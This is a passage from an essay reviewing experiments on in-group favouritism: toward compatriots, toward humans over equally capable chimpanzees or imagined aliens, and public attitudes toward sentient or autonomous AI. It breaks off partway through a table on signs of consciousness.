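Each participant made twelve such decisions with different partners and never learned what the partners had done. Four partners were from the participant's own nation, four were from other nations, and four had no stated nationality. Participants sent about 41% of their units on average. They sent more to compatriots than to the other partners, whom the researchers pooled into one group. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions. It was positive in all 42 nations, ranging from 0.05 in Peru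 to 0.44 in Venezuela, and statistically significant in 39.

Most participants made hypothetical decisions. In Brazil, India and Poland, however, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to play for real money, and these participants favoured compatriots as much as those who made hypothetical decisions.

The averages hide considerable differences between individuals. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalysed the same data and found that 48% of participants had sent more to compatriots, 32% had sent less and 20% had treated everyone alike. Many in the first two groups may have had no real preference, because someone who varies their choices at random over twelve decisions will almost never treat every kind of partner exactly alike. Even so, cooperating more with compatriots is far from universal.

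Participants' politics made very little difference. *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) found that people who placed themselves nearer the liberal end of a scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal sent slightly more to everybody (a correlation of 0.03) and favoured compatriots slightly less (-0.02). The link with favouring compatriots was statistically significant in only six nations. Ideology was linked somewhat more strongly to how much people said they identified with the world as a whole (0.11). As with the money task, the links between politics and behaviour were stronger in richer countries.

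### Whether people expect something back

This gap could come from concern for compatriots, from the expectation of better treatment from them, or from both. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) argue that researchers had not yet established how much each contributes. According to bounded generalised reciprocity, the theory based on expectations, people help members of their group to keep a good reputation within it, since other members may then help them in return.

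If reputation were the whole explanation, people should favour compatriots only when others can see what they do. The 42-nation experiment tested this by publishing half of each participant's decisions on a website under a nickname. Participants sent slightly more to every kind of partner when they knew their choices would be public, but the gap between compatriots and others hardly changed. This counts against reputation as the main cause, although participants had little at stake under a nickname made of two letters and two numbers. A real reputation among one's neighbours might have more influence.

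Participants expected compatriots to send more, and those expectations were correlated with favouring compatriots. The estimated effect through expectations was 0.06, compared with 0.29 for the whole gap. If the two numbers are comparable, expectations account for about a fifth of the gap. Even that may be too high, because a person who likes compatriots may assume that they feel the same way. Expectations also matter only to a player who wants to match the other person's generosity, since a selfish player earns more by keeping her units whatever her partner does.

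Other tasks leave even less room for reciprocity. In the money task of Cappelen and colleagues, neither recipient makes any decision, and people still give the compatriot much more. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* uses a trust game that also separates the two explanations. One player sends money, the researchers triple it, and the other player decides how much to return. British participants returned more to other Britons than to foreigners, even though the returning player moves last and has nothing further to gain.

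Selfish calculation is also a poor explanation for who favours their own group most. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, participants who generally cared more about other people's payoffs distinguished more sharply between members of their own group and outsiders. This must be partly because selfish people give little to anyone and so have little scope to discriminate. Still, much of the favouritism evidently comes from people who are willing to pay to benefit someone else.

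Expected reciprocity therefore explains at most some of the gap, and a preference for compatriots explains much of the rest. That preference could itself be a habit that people learned or inherited because favouring insiders was usually beneficial, but it would still affect whom they help as any other preference does.

### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

The partners without a stated nationality give researchers a baseline for testing whether people send extra to compatriots or hold back from foreigners. Romano and colleagues found no sign that people sent less to foreigners than to unidentified partners. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu had reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 meta-analysis of 212 experiments with many kinds of group. They also found a gap of similar size whether or not participants played for real money.

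The comparison between foreign and unidentified partners may not reveal a penalty against foreigners, because participants in a worldwide study may have assumed that an unidentified partner was probably foreign. Someone who penalised foreigners would then send the same amount to both. Players also cannot hurt anyone in the game, since the worst they can do is send nothing.

*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* describes a contest game between an attacker and a defender, who each start with ten units. Both decide how many units to spend on the fight, and they lose whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, he takes everything the defender has left. People in 51 nations spent more against compatriots than against foreigners, both in attack and in defence, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

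The same person can treat compatriots better than foreigners in one game and worse in another. In a representative British sample, those who favoured other Britons in the trust game were neither more nor less likely to compete harder against them in the contest. The researchers suggest that people compete most with those who want the same scarce resources, who are often their neighbours. So people who give less to foreigners than to compatriots are not necessarily more willing to take from foreigners, at least when individuals play for small sums. This may not hold for governments in a real conflict.

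### Which foreigners people favour

This section has so far treated foreigners as a single group. In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations* (PNAS Nexus, November 2025), Clemens, Orifici and colleagues asked 6,182 people to share money with someone from each of 25 named nations, including their own. For each nation, participants chose six times between ways of dividing an experimental currency between themselves and the recipient. The researchers paid out real money for one randomly selected decision per participant. They converted the choices into an angle, which is larger the more a participant values the recipient's payoff alongside their own.

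Almost 90% of participants shared more with compatriots than with people from other countries, according to the University of Cologne's *People like to share*, compared with 48% in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference is probably partly due to the method. Averages over six choices for each of 25 nations contain less random variation than four decisions about compatriots, and a person who sees her own nation in a list of 25 may think harder about nationality. The 90% would include anyone who shared only slightly more with compatriots, so it doesn't show that the preference was strong.

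People were more generous towards nations that resembled their own in culture or in the stereotypes they held about them. They were less generous towards nations with which their own country was or had been in conflict. People in wealthy countries gave more to those in poorer ones, perhaps to reduce inequality. Overall, people were most generous to Ghanaians and Kenyans and least generous to Americans and Chinese people.

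The importance of similarity is compatible with the 42-nation experiment, in which favouritism was unrelated to cultural distance, because the two studies tested different things. The earlier one compared how strongly culturally distant nations, such as Japan and Morocco, favour their own people, and found no difference. Clemens and colleagues tested whether the Japanese treat a Moroccan worse than they treat someone from a more similar culture. Every nation could favour its own people equally and still prefer some foreigners to others.

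This variation is a reason to doubt any single moral weight for "foreigners". A Finn might treat a Swede nearly as well as another Finn, treat a Kenyan better than a Swede because Kenya is poorer, and give least to a Russian because of the war in Ukraine. Apparent favouritism towards compatriots may therefore partly be favouritism towards people who seem similar and friendly, as compatriots usually do.

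People also shared more with individuals from nations whose governments voted like their own in the United Nations General Assembly. This correlation doesn't show whether citizens learn whom to like from their governments or governments follow their citizens' sympathies.

### Giving through the state

Rich countries send most of their official foreign aid through governments, and people may want the state to follow different rules from their own. Athias and Ventelou (2026), in *The Heart Has Reasons That Reason Cannot Understand*, asked a representative sample of French adults to split a hypothetical €40 between a French national and an outsider, both living in France. Respondents first divided the money themselves, then said how the French state should divide €40 from its general budget, and finally how it should divide €40 reserved for healthcare.

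The same people gave the outsider about 10% less through the state budget than in private, and about 4% less through healthcare. These differences are modest, since they are percentages of the outsider's average share. Question order may also have contributed, because respondents always made their personal choice first and might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for political views and trust in government, and it was larger among people who did better on a short reasoning test.

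One plausible explanation is that people think a state has a special duty to its citizens that an individual does not. The Finnish tax inspector might give as much of her own money to a Peruvian as to a Finn, but object if her office did the same with Finnish taxes. Another possibility is that healthcare narrows the gap because people regard medical treatment as a basic need. Both explanations are guesses, because Athias and Ventelou did not ask respondents for their reasons.

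They also compared the splits with how much participants contributed to a common fund in a game. Among people who were equally universalist in private, those who wanted the state to be more universalist contributed less. This fits the idea that some people want to help outsiders through taxes instead of voluntary gifts. Looking only at these people's donations would underestimate their concern for others.

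Neither kind of choice therefore reliably predicts the other. Both recipients in the French study lived in France, where an outsider may also pay taxes and use the same hospitals, so the gap could be larger for people abroad. If it is, some of the 45% in Fabre's survey who say they vote in the interests of humans or sentient beings could be generous to foreigners in private and still prefer a government that puts its own citizens first.

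## Whom people save when humans compete with animals or extraterrestrials

A lifeguard who rescues a swimmer before a dog may do so because the swimmer is human, or because the swimmer can plan, reason and talk. Humans and animals differ in both species and mental capacity, so the choice does not reveal which difference matters. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), millions of people around the world judged online whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. One of their strongest preferences was for sparing humans over animals.

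In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues ran six experiments to look for the reason for this preference. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,919; most of the others had failed checks on attention or understanding. The researchers described non-humans with the same mental capacities as the humans they were competing with. If people still save the human, then species itself matters to them, or something else that they associate with it.

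### Humans and equally capable chimpanzees

In the first experiment, participants read a fairly realistic story about scientists studying how chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solve puzzles. Some of the humans and chimpanzees could not plan or recognise themselves as individuals. Others had some language, could make simple plans and had a basic sense of right and wrong. Participants were explicitly told that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all could suffer equally. Two individuals then caught a lethal disease, and there was only enough medicine for one.

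The second experiment went further, with technology that could raise a chimpanzee's abilities to or above the level of a typical human. In both experiments, participants could answer that saving either individual was equally right.

| Experiment and comparison | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: both less able | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| First: both more able | 78% | 19% | 3% |
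| First: human more able | 86% | 14% | 1% |
| First: chimpanzee more able | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Second: equally able | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Second: human more able | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Second: chimpanzee more able | 53% | 18% | 29% |

Mental capacity is only part of the reason people put humans first. Most participants saved the human even when the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental abilities. However, in the second experiment, the share who saved the human fell from 85% when the human was more able to 53% when the chimpanzee was more able, which is not reliably more than half.

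In these two cases, 85% saved the human when the human was more able, but only 29% saved the chimpanzee when the chimpanzee was. The two figures would be equal if people cared only about ability, so the gap between them also gives a rough measure of how much species matters.

Participants also treated ability as more important among chimpanzees than among humans. In the second experiment, 62% saved the more able of two chimpanzees, while 51% saved the more able of two humans. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this difference could itself be speciesist, since people are judging animals by a standard they are reluctant to apply to one another. Many people think it wrong to rank human lives by intelligence.

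Humans' ability to reason may still justify putting them first, but it does not explain why most of these participants chose the human over an equally capable chimpanzee.

### Extraterrestrials and the typical member of a species

A more sophisticated defence of favouring humans bases an individual's status on what is typical of its species. The chimpanzee experiments cannot rule out that people chose on this basis, because even a brilliant chimpanzee belongs to a species that is typically far less intelligent than humans.

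Caviola and colleagues therefore gave two groups of participants different accounts of the Atlans, their invented extraterrestrials. The first group read that typical Atlans are as intelligent as humans, but that a few are severely disabled and have minds like a monkey's. The second group read that typical Atlans have minds like a monkey's, but that a few are as intelligent as humans. Both groups then faced the same choices. If people judge individuals by what is typical of their species, the first group should have given Atlans with monkey-like minds more priority than the second group did, because only the first group had read that such Atlans belonged to an intelligent species.

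A third group chose between humans and monkeys. These are the average shares across four dilemmas, in which the abilities of the individuals varied:

| Non-human species | Save the human | Flip a coin | Save the non-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlans, typically as intelligent as humans | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Atlans, typically like monkeys | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Monkeys | 85% | 8% | 6% |

The two groups who read about Atlans did not differ significantly. Caviola and colleagues conclude, a little too strongly, that their findings rule out the typical abilities of a species as an explanation for why people put humans first. The difference of 5 percentage points is in the direction this explanation predicts, and with fewer than 200 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 15 points. But even 15 points would be much too small to explain the general preference for humans,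 and more than half of the participants preferred humans to a species that was typically just as intelligent.

An individual's own abilities mattered more. When a human with a basic mind competed with an Atlan with an advanced one, the average answer was almost exactly at the scale's midpoint, "flip a coin". Answers varied widely, though, so many participants must have favoured either the human or the Atlan.

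### Whom a non-human should save

In all these experiments, the rescuer was human. A participant who saved the human might have thought either that all beings should put their own species first (species-relativism) or that humans are worth more, no matter who is choosing (species-absolutism). Caviola and colleagues distinguished these views by varying the rescuer's species.

In one scenario, an accident had locked some chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans of similar ability inside a research facility, and only one individual could bring them food. When the rescuer was human, 79% of participants said he should feed the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should feed the chimpanzees. Both figures would have been 100% if every participant had been a relativist, and the second would have been zero if every participant had been an absolutist. Participants had to choose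 one side in this version. When they could also answer that both actions were equally right, their average answer about the chimpanzee rescuer was close to neutral.

About 14% of participants misunderstood this task, thinking it asked whether a human or a chimpanzee is more moral. The researchers excluded 109 of the 503 people they recruited, but including them did not change the pattern.

The next experiment used two species of extraterrestrial, Atlans and Bredlans, both as intelligent as humans. One group of participants judged what a human rescuer should do, and another judged what an Atlan rescuer should do.

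| Rescuer | Choice between | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human and Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Atlan | Human and Atlan | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Human | Atlan and Bredlan | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| Atlan | Atlan and Bredlan | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Human | Human and Bredlan | 48% | 51% | 1% |
| Atlan | Human and Bredlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |

The choice between saving an Atlan and saving a Bredlan is the clearest evidence for relativism, because no human stands to gain or lose. Almost everybody told a human rescuer to flip a coin, but 46% told an Atlan rescuer to save the Atlan. The two cases differed only in whether the rescuer belonged to the same species as one of the victims.

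The last row of the table is the best test of absolutism. An Atlan is neither human nor Bredlan, so a relativist has no reason to say it should save one over the other. An absolutist should tell the Atlan to save the human, and only 18% of participants did. Another 10% preferred the Bredlan, perhaps partly through carelessness, so the true share of absolutists may be below 18%. It therefore seems that only a minority believe humans are worth more than other equally intelligent beings regardless of who is choosing.

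Participants were nevertheless more willing to let humans favour humans (56%) than to let Atlans favour Atlans (40%). Caviola and colleagues interpret this as mild absolutism, possibly of a kind that people would reject if they noticed it. It may also be a double standard, with people tolerating favouritism more in their own group than in others.

The same distinction applies to nations. Caviola and colleagues compare relativism to the attitude of an American who says "America first" and accepts that a French person will say "France first", and absolutism to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to all other nations. Favouring one's family usually resembles relativism, since parents who put their own children first generally think other parents should put theirs first.

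Personal ties can also matter more than species. Caviola and colleagues cite a study by Topolski and colleagues (2013) in which a significant number of people would have saved their own pet before a foreign tourist. These people are unlikely to have believed that humans always come before animals.

Coin-flipping was very common throughout this experiment. About half the participants thought even a human rescuer should be impartial between a human and an equally intelligent extraterrestrial. The researchers expected religious people to be more absolutist, because some religions give humanity a special place in the cosmos, but they found no significant link with religiosity.

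### Harming some to help others

People might think it right to help their own species first but wrong to harm another species to do so. In the last of their six experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked some participants whether to help a human or a non-human, and others whether to actively harm a non-human if this was the only way to help a human. The human and the non-human always had equal abilities.

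When choosing between a human and an Atlan, 63% of participants would help the human first, but only 35% would harm the Atlan to help the human. With a monkey instead of an Atlan, the figures were 82% and 57%. Similarly, the money and cooperation experiments found that people who favour compatriots are not necessarily willing to harm foreigners. However, the questions about harm included the option of doing nothing and the questions about helping did not, so some participants may have refused to harm the non-human only because they preferred inaction. People would presumably have protected the human more strongly if every option had involved harming somebody.

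The difference between Atlans and monkeys is harder to explain. Participants read that typical Atlans have basic minds, and rated them and monkeys as about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans. But they saw monkeys as much more animal-like. Caviola and colleagues therefore suggest that people have a specific bias against animals, in addition to any bias in favour of humans. They treat this idea as exploratory, because people may instead find clever monkeys hard to imagine, or feel a special obligation towards visitors from space.

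If the bias is real, the experiments with chimpanzees overestimate how strongly people favour humans over other intelligent beings. The results for Atlans, where between 55% and 63% of people put the human first, are then a better guide to how people would treat a species that humans have never eaten or caged.

Favouring humans can also affect which moral rules people apply, even when no human competes with an animal. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". This principle permits killing one animal to save five, but forbids killing one human to save five humans. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, tested whether ordinary people think this way.

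In one of ten studies, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals of one species. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect ten healthy individuals of the same species, who would die. Participants rated infecting them from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average was 2.85 for humans, 4.35 for dogs and 4.85 for pigs. About 65% said that killing ten humans would never be right, however many others it saved, compared with 36% for dogs and 25% for pigs.

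Nozick's principle therefore only partly describes what people think. They object far more strongly to sacrificing humans than animals, but they do not judge the sacrifice of animals only by how many others it saves. If they did, the ratings for pigs should have been close to 7. People seem to have one rule against sacrificing individuals, which becomes weaker the less they value the species.

These ratings mix two motives, because a person may accept killing one to save five if she strongly wants to save lives or if she is only weakly averse to killing. To separate the motives, the researchers gave 113 people five dilemmas in which killing saved more lives and five in which it saved fewer, such as killing five to save one for a selfish reward. The analysis assumes that concern for the best outcome decides a person's answer with probability *U*. Otherwise, aversion to harm makes her reject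 the killing with probability *D*.

- She rejects killing one to save five with probability (1 − *U*) × *D*.
- She rejects killing five to save one with probability *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*, because both motives count against it.

Subtracting the first probability from the second leaves *U*, and *D* is the first probability divided by 1 − *U*. The researchers converted the ratings into probabilities of rejection, with 1 on the scale as 100% and 7 as 0%. Applying the formulas to the average ratings gives these approximate figures:

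| | Rejects killing few to save many | Rejects killing many to save few | Concern for outcome (*U*) | Aversion to harm (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Pigs | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Participants were far less averse to causing harm when saving pigs than when saving humans. Their concern for saving as many as possible was similar for both, slightly higher for pigs but not significantly so.

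People were more willing to sacrifice animals than humans partly because they believed animals suffer less. But across the ten studies, this preference remained even when the researchers described the animals as more intelligent and more capable of suffering than some humans. It cannot come from a duty to help one's own species first, because in these comparisons the individuals sacrificed and the individuals saved always belonged to the same species. It could come from giving humans greater moral weight, or from a special duty not to kill one's own kind.

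### Feeling and reasoning

*Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) compared participants encouraged to rely on emotion with others encouraged to rely on deliberation. Those who relied on emotion favoured humans over animals less, although they favoured dogs over other animals more. The first result is contrary to what one might expect if people put humans first on instinct and became more impartial when they thought carefully.

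Caviola and Capraro explain this by distinguishing between liking an animal and thinking it has high moral status. People feel affection for animals, especially dogs, but on reflection they judge that humans matter more and that dogs matter about as much as pigs. Deliberation therefore increased one kind of speciesism, favouring humans over animals, and reduced another, favouring dogs over pigs. It may have led people to the view they would endorse after careful thought, or only to the one their society had taught them to defend.

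### Whether participants accepted the premises

All these conclusions depend on whether participants believed what they read about the minds of chimpanzees and Atlans. Someone who doubted that any chimpanzee could match a human mentally would save the human because of that doubt rather than because of species itself.

In the first chimpanzee experiment, Caviola and colleagues checked this by asking participants to rate each individual's mental capacities from 0 to 100. They excluded 41 people who rated a chimpanzee at least five points below the equivalent human. The pattern was the same when they excluded no one, and when they also excluded people who thought the chimpanzees suffered less. Disbelief is therefore unlikely to explain most of the preference for humans in that experiment. The check in the first Atlan experiment was weaker because it covered only the typical member of each species.

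Participants could also have accepted that two minds were equal overall but imagined that they had different strengths. For example, they might have assumed that the human was better at moral judgement and the chimpanzee at practical problems, and valued moral judgement more. The researchers think this unlikely, because the text described the capacities as exactly the same.

Two individuals with equal minds may also differ in other ways that matter. A chimpanzee normally has fewer years left than a human of the same age, and participants may have imagined grieving parents for the human but not for the chimpanzee. A completely impartial person could save the human for either reason. This objection is weaker against the Atlan experiments, since nobody knows how long Atlans live or how they mourn, although participants may have imagined these details.

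Another limitation is that the choices were hypothetical. In an experiment that Caviola and colleagues describe, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) showed participants two cages of mice connected to an electric shock machine. Five mice would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. Of the people who only had the situation described to them, 66% said they would press the button, but 84% of those who faced the real cages pressed it. People's answers about rescuing humans may differ from their behaviour by as much, and in either direction. Some people who want to seem fair will say they would flip a coin, and others who want to seem loyal will say they would save the human.

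The participants in *Humans first* were all Americans who were paid less than a dollar to take online surveys. The Moral Machine results suggest that people in much of the world prefer humans to animals, but not that they do so for the same reasons. The specific bias against animals could take a very different form in a culture that reveres cows or eats dogs. Children also put humans first much less than adults do.

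### Speciesism and other prejudices

Philosophers have long argued over whether favouring humans is like racism. Psychologists can test the narrower claim that people who favour humans also tend to be racist. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) developed the Speciesism Scale for this purpose. People rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including that "animals always count for less than humans" morally, and that it is acceptable to keep animals in circuses or to trade them like possessions. Scores are stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two tests taken four weeks apart.

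The researchers gave the scale to 242 Americans along with established measures of other attitudes, including social dominance orientation, or support for hierarchy and inequality between social groups. The second column of figures shows the correlations that remain among people with the same level of social dominance orientation.

| Attitude | Correlation with speciesism | After controlling for social dominance orientation |
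|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | – |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Political conservatism | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

People who scored higher on speciesism were somewhat more prejudiced against other humans. The link with racism disappeared after the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation, which fits the idea that people who approve of hierarchy among humans also approve of it between species. But the correlation between racism and speciesism was only 0.32, so differences in racism account for about 10% of the differences in speciesism, and a speciesist may well not be racist.

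In one study, 140 Americans divided 100 points between pairs of charities that could each spare one individual a day of suffering for the same price. The researchers then donated $100 in line with the answers. On average, participants gave 68 points to humans and 32 to animals. They gave 72 to severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to chimpanzees, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent. People with higher speciesism scores gave more to the humans in both cases, after controlling for their beliefs about intelligence and suffering.

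In another study, 99 students in Britain chose between giving written feedback to a charity for homeless people and to one seeking legal rights for chimpanzees. Two thirds chose the homeless charity, and the odds of choosing it roughly tripled with each additional point on the scale. Students who later picked a meat snack also scored higher than those who picked a vegetarian one, but this difference was not quite significant after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. In both studies, the link may be partly artificial, because the students completed the scale first and some may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to be consistent.

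The charity choice also complicates the link between favouring humans and prejudice. Students who helped homeless people were, on average, more empathic and less supportive of social hierarchy than those who helped chimpanzees. Caviola and colleagues give little weight to this because very few students supported hierarchy at all, and they found no such difference in an online pilot study. Still, a person can put humans first out of sympathy for those in need.

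This is the most direct evidence on whether favouring one's species goes together with favouring some groups of humans over others, but it does not cover favouring one's nation. The racism scale measures attitudes to Black Americans, who are the respondents' compatriots, and sexism is not about nations either. The Finnish tax inspector, who puts compatriots first out of a special duty, might score low on every prejudice in the table.

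Politics only weakly links identifying with one's country to favouring humans. Waytz and colleagues found that more conservative Americans identified more with their country (a correlation of 0.28) and gave a larger share of their concern to humans (0.32). If politics were the only link between these two tendencies, the correlation between them would be about 0.09 (0.28 × 0.32).

A better test would be to ask the same people to split money between a compatriot and a foreigner, then to choose whether to save a human or an equally intelligent Atlan. If those who gave the compatriot more also saved the human more often, the two kinds of favouritism would probably have a common source. That source could be prejudice, as the correlations with the Speciesism Scale suggest, or a general belief in special duties to one's own group, as the popularity of species-relativism suggests. Asking participants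 what the foreigner and the Atlan should do in the same position would help to distinguish these two explanations.

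## How people regard artificial minds

A human and an extraterrestrial are both living things, but a machine might one day reason as well as either, and perhaps feel, without being biologically alive. People might refuse it concern because they doubt that it feels anything, because they fear it, or because it isn't human. Only the third reason resembles favouring humans over equally intelligent Atlans. The first two are compatible with impartial concern. A woman who deletes a chatbot because she is sure it feels nothing may still weigh all interests equally, and a man who locks up a dangerous machine may only be protecting himself, as he would from a dangerous human.

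### What Americans say about sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that wants people to widen their moral circles, has surveyed Americans about artificial minds since 2021. Many of its questions are about imagined AIs that can feel. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reported that 75% of the first 1,232 respondents thought sentient AIs deserved respect, and 48% thought they belonged in the moral circle. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", but only 38% favoured giving them legal rights.

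The most recent wave with published results appears to be that of late 2024, although Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another in 2025. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, give results from a representative sample of 1,099 adults:

| Belief about sentient robots or AIs | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| They already exist | 17% | 45% | 38% |
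| They are possible | 35% | 25% | 40% |

Doubt is therefore common, but only a quarter of Americans rule sentient AI out.

In the same survey, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. People could support a ban out of fear of such AI or out of concern for it, since someone who expects humans to mistreat sentient machines has a good reason to oppose building any. It is unclear whether support has grown, because the organisation has published both 62% and 69% as the figure for 2023.

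In a June 2026 poll of registered voters, 77% thought AI should always be treated as "a tool controlled by humans", according to The Center Square's news report *Poll* (2026). Only 11% said advanced AI systems should "eventually be eligible for legal rights" or personhood, and 12% were unsure. Among voters under 30, 21% favoured eligibility.

Much of the drop from 38% to 11% may come from doubt that AI can be sentient, so it does not show that opinion has hardened. Respondents to the earlier question had to suppose that the AI was sentient, while the later question was about advanced AI and included "tool" as the alternative. A voter who thinks no machine will ever feel could call AI a tool and still want rights for a machine that did feel.

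In this poll, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to favour eventual rights for AI, at 11% each. Liberals tend to extend moral concern to animals more than conservatives do, but there was no such difference over AI.

### Which artificial beings people would protect

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) described artificial beings to respondents in detail, rather than asking about "sentient AI" and leaving them to imagine the machine. The study was a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to learn which features of a product buyers value. Each of 1,163 Americans saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied on eleven features, and each participant saw seven of them.

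The researchers varied every feature at random, which separates features that normally go together. A real robot that expresses emotion may also have a face and work as a companion, so people's sympathy for it could come from any of these. In the experiment, the beings that expressed emotion had, on average, the same mix of bodies, jobs and other features as those that did not. If participants chose the expressive ones more often, the expression of emotion must have caused this.

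Expressing emotion made a large difference. The published effects imply that participants chose about 39% of the beings that expressed no emotion and 61% of those that expressed it "to a great extent". This difference of 22 percentage points is an average over all the combinations of features in which emotional expression appeared.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
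| Acts on moral judgements | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | No body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | Not at all | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | Not at all | 9.1 |
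| Is highly intelligent | Somewhat intelligent | 8.4 |
| Has a robot-like body | No body | 6.6 |

The eleventh feature was the being's purpose. Participants were 8 to 12 points more likely to protect a social companion than a being made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

The table probably understates the importance of intelligence, because every being had at least some. The same step from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added about 12 points for moral judgement and 8 for cooperation. Participants therefore cared about intelligence roughly as much as cooperation, but less than whether the being acted morally.

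Four of the five strongest features concern how well a being gets on with humans. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat, and so show the most concern for it only if its intentions seem good. Their explanation is plausible, but a machine that expresses emotion also seems more likely to have feelings. The researchers described behaviour rather than feelings, because some people believe no machine can feel. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people sympathised with an expressive machine because it seemed friendly or because it seemed to have feelings.

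The effect of the human-like body is also ambiguous. It was 9 points larger than the effect of a robot-like body, perhaps because participants favoured things that look human. Ladak and colleagues think it less likely that participants took the body as a sign of a mind, because the descriptions already included other such signs, but participants could easily have treated the body as one more. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked the AIs that seemed more human, which fits either explanation.

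Every choice was also between two machines, so even someone who thinks harming a robot is no worse than breaking a toaster had to pick one. The experiment therefore ranks artificial beings against each other but doesn't show how much people care about the highest-ranked one.

### Feeling, independence and fear

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate a machine's feelings from its independence. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came, then decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the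 last two tested all four combinations.

Participants largely accepted the descriptions, rating the sentient Corion's capacity to feel at 69 and the non-sentient one's at 6 on a scale from 0 to 100. This study has an advantage over the conjoint experiment because its descriptions specify whether the Corion can feel.

Either quality increased people's concern for AIs. In the largest experiment, participants who read that Corion had neither quality showed the least concern, but those who read that it had both were not reliably more concerned than those who read that it had one. The effects were small, and each quality explained at most about 2% of the variation in concern. This may be partly because the questions were about how people should treat robots and AIs in general, and a story about one assistant is unlikely to change many people's views on all of them.

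The researchers conclude that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does. Their evidence is mixed. Sentience had the larger average effect across the four experiments combined, but that average included ratings of Corion's mind, where sentience had a far bigger influence. On the questions about treatment, autonomy had the larger effect in the first two experiments (0.44 standard deviations, against 0.24 for sentience), and sentience did in the last two.

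In all three experiments that varied autonomy, participants who read about an autonomous Corion were also more likely to agree that AI may harm people. Sentience had this effect in only one of three. Autonomy therefore increased both fear and moral concern, so a more frightening machine need not receive less sympathy. But the researchers did not vary whether Corion was friendly or hostile, and people might well stop caring about a sentient machine that had threatened them.

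Many Americans are afraid of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September 2026 survey in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that about eight in ten told another pollster it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. These figures don't show whether people who fear AI care less about what happens to a machine.

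In the Corion experiments, fear also did not translate directly into support for bans on advanced AI. Autonomy had no clear effect on that support. Sentience increased it in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the largest.

### How many lives a sign of consciousness is worth

People cannot observe a machine's feelings, so they must judge from its behaviour and construction. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, tested which signs matter, using imaginary aliens so that participants' opinions of real animals or machines would not interfere. Two species differed in only one respect. For example, both could see, but only one could distinguish very similar shades of red. A fire trapped a group of each species, and participants could save only one group.

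The group with the sign always had ten members. The first participant chose between two groups of ten. If he saved the group with the sign, the next participant chose between ten with the sign and eleven without it. If he saved the other group, the next participant chose between ten with the sign and nine without it. After many participants, the size of the group without the sign hovers around the point where people are equally likely to save either group. Dividing that size by ten gives an exchange rate between the two kinds of life.

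These are the results from the second of three experiments, with 212 participants:

| What distinguishes the species | Aliens without it that equal ten with it |
|---|---|
| Tells similar objects apart | 16.2 |
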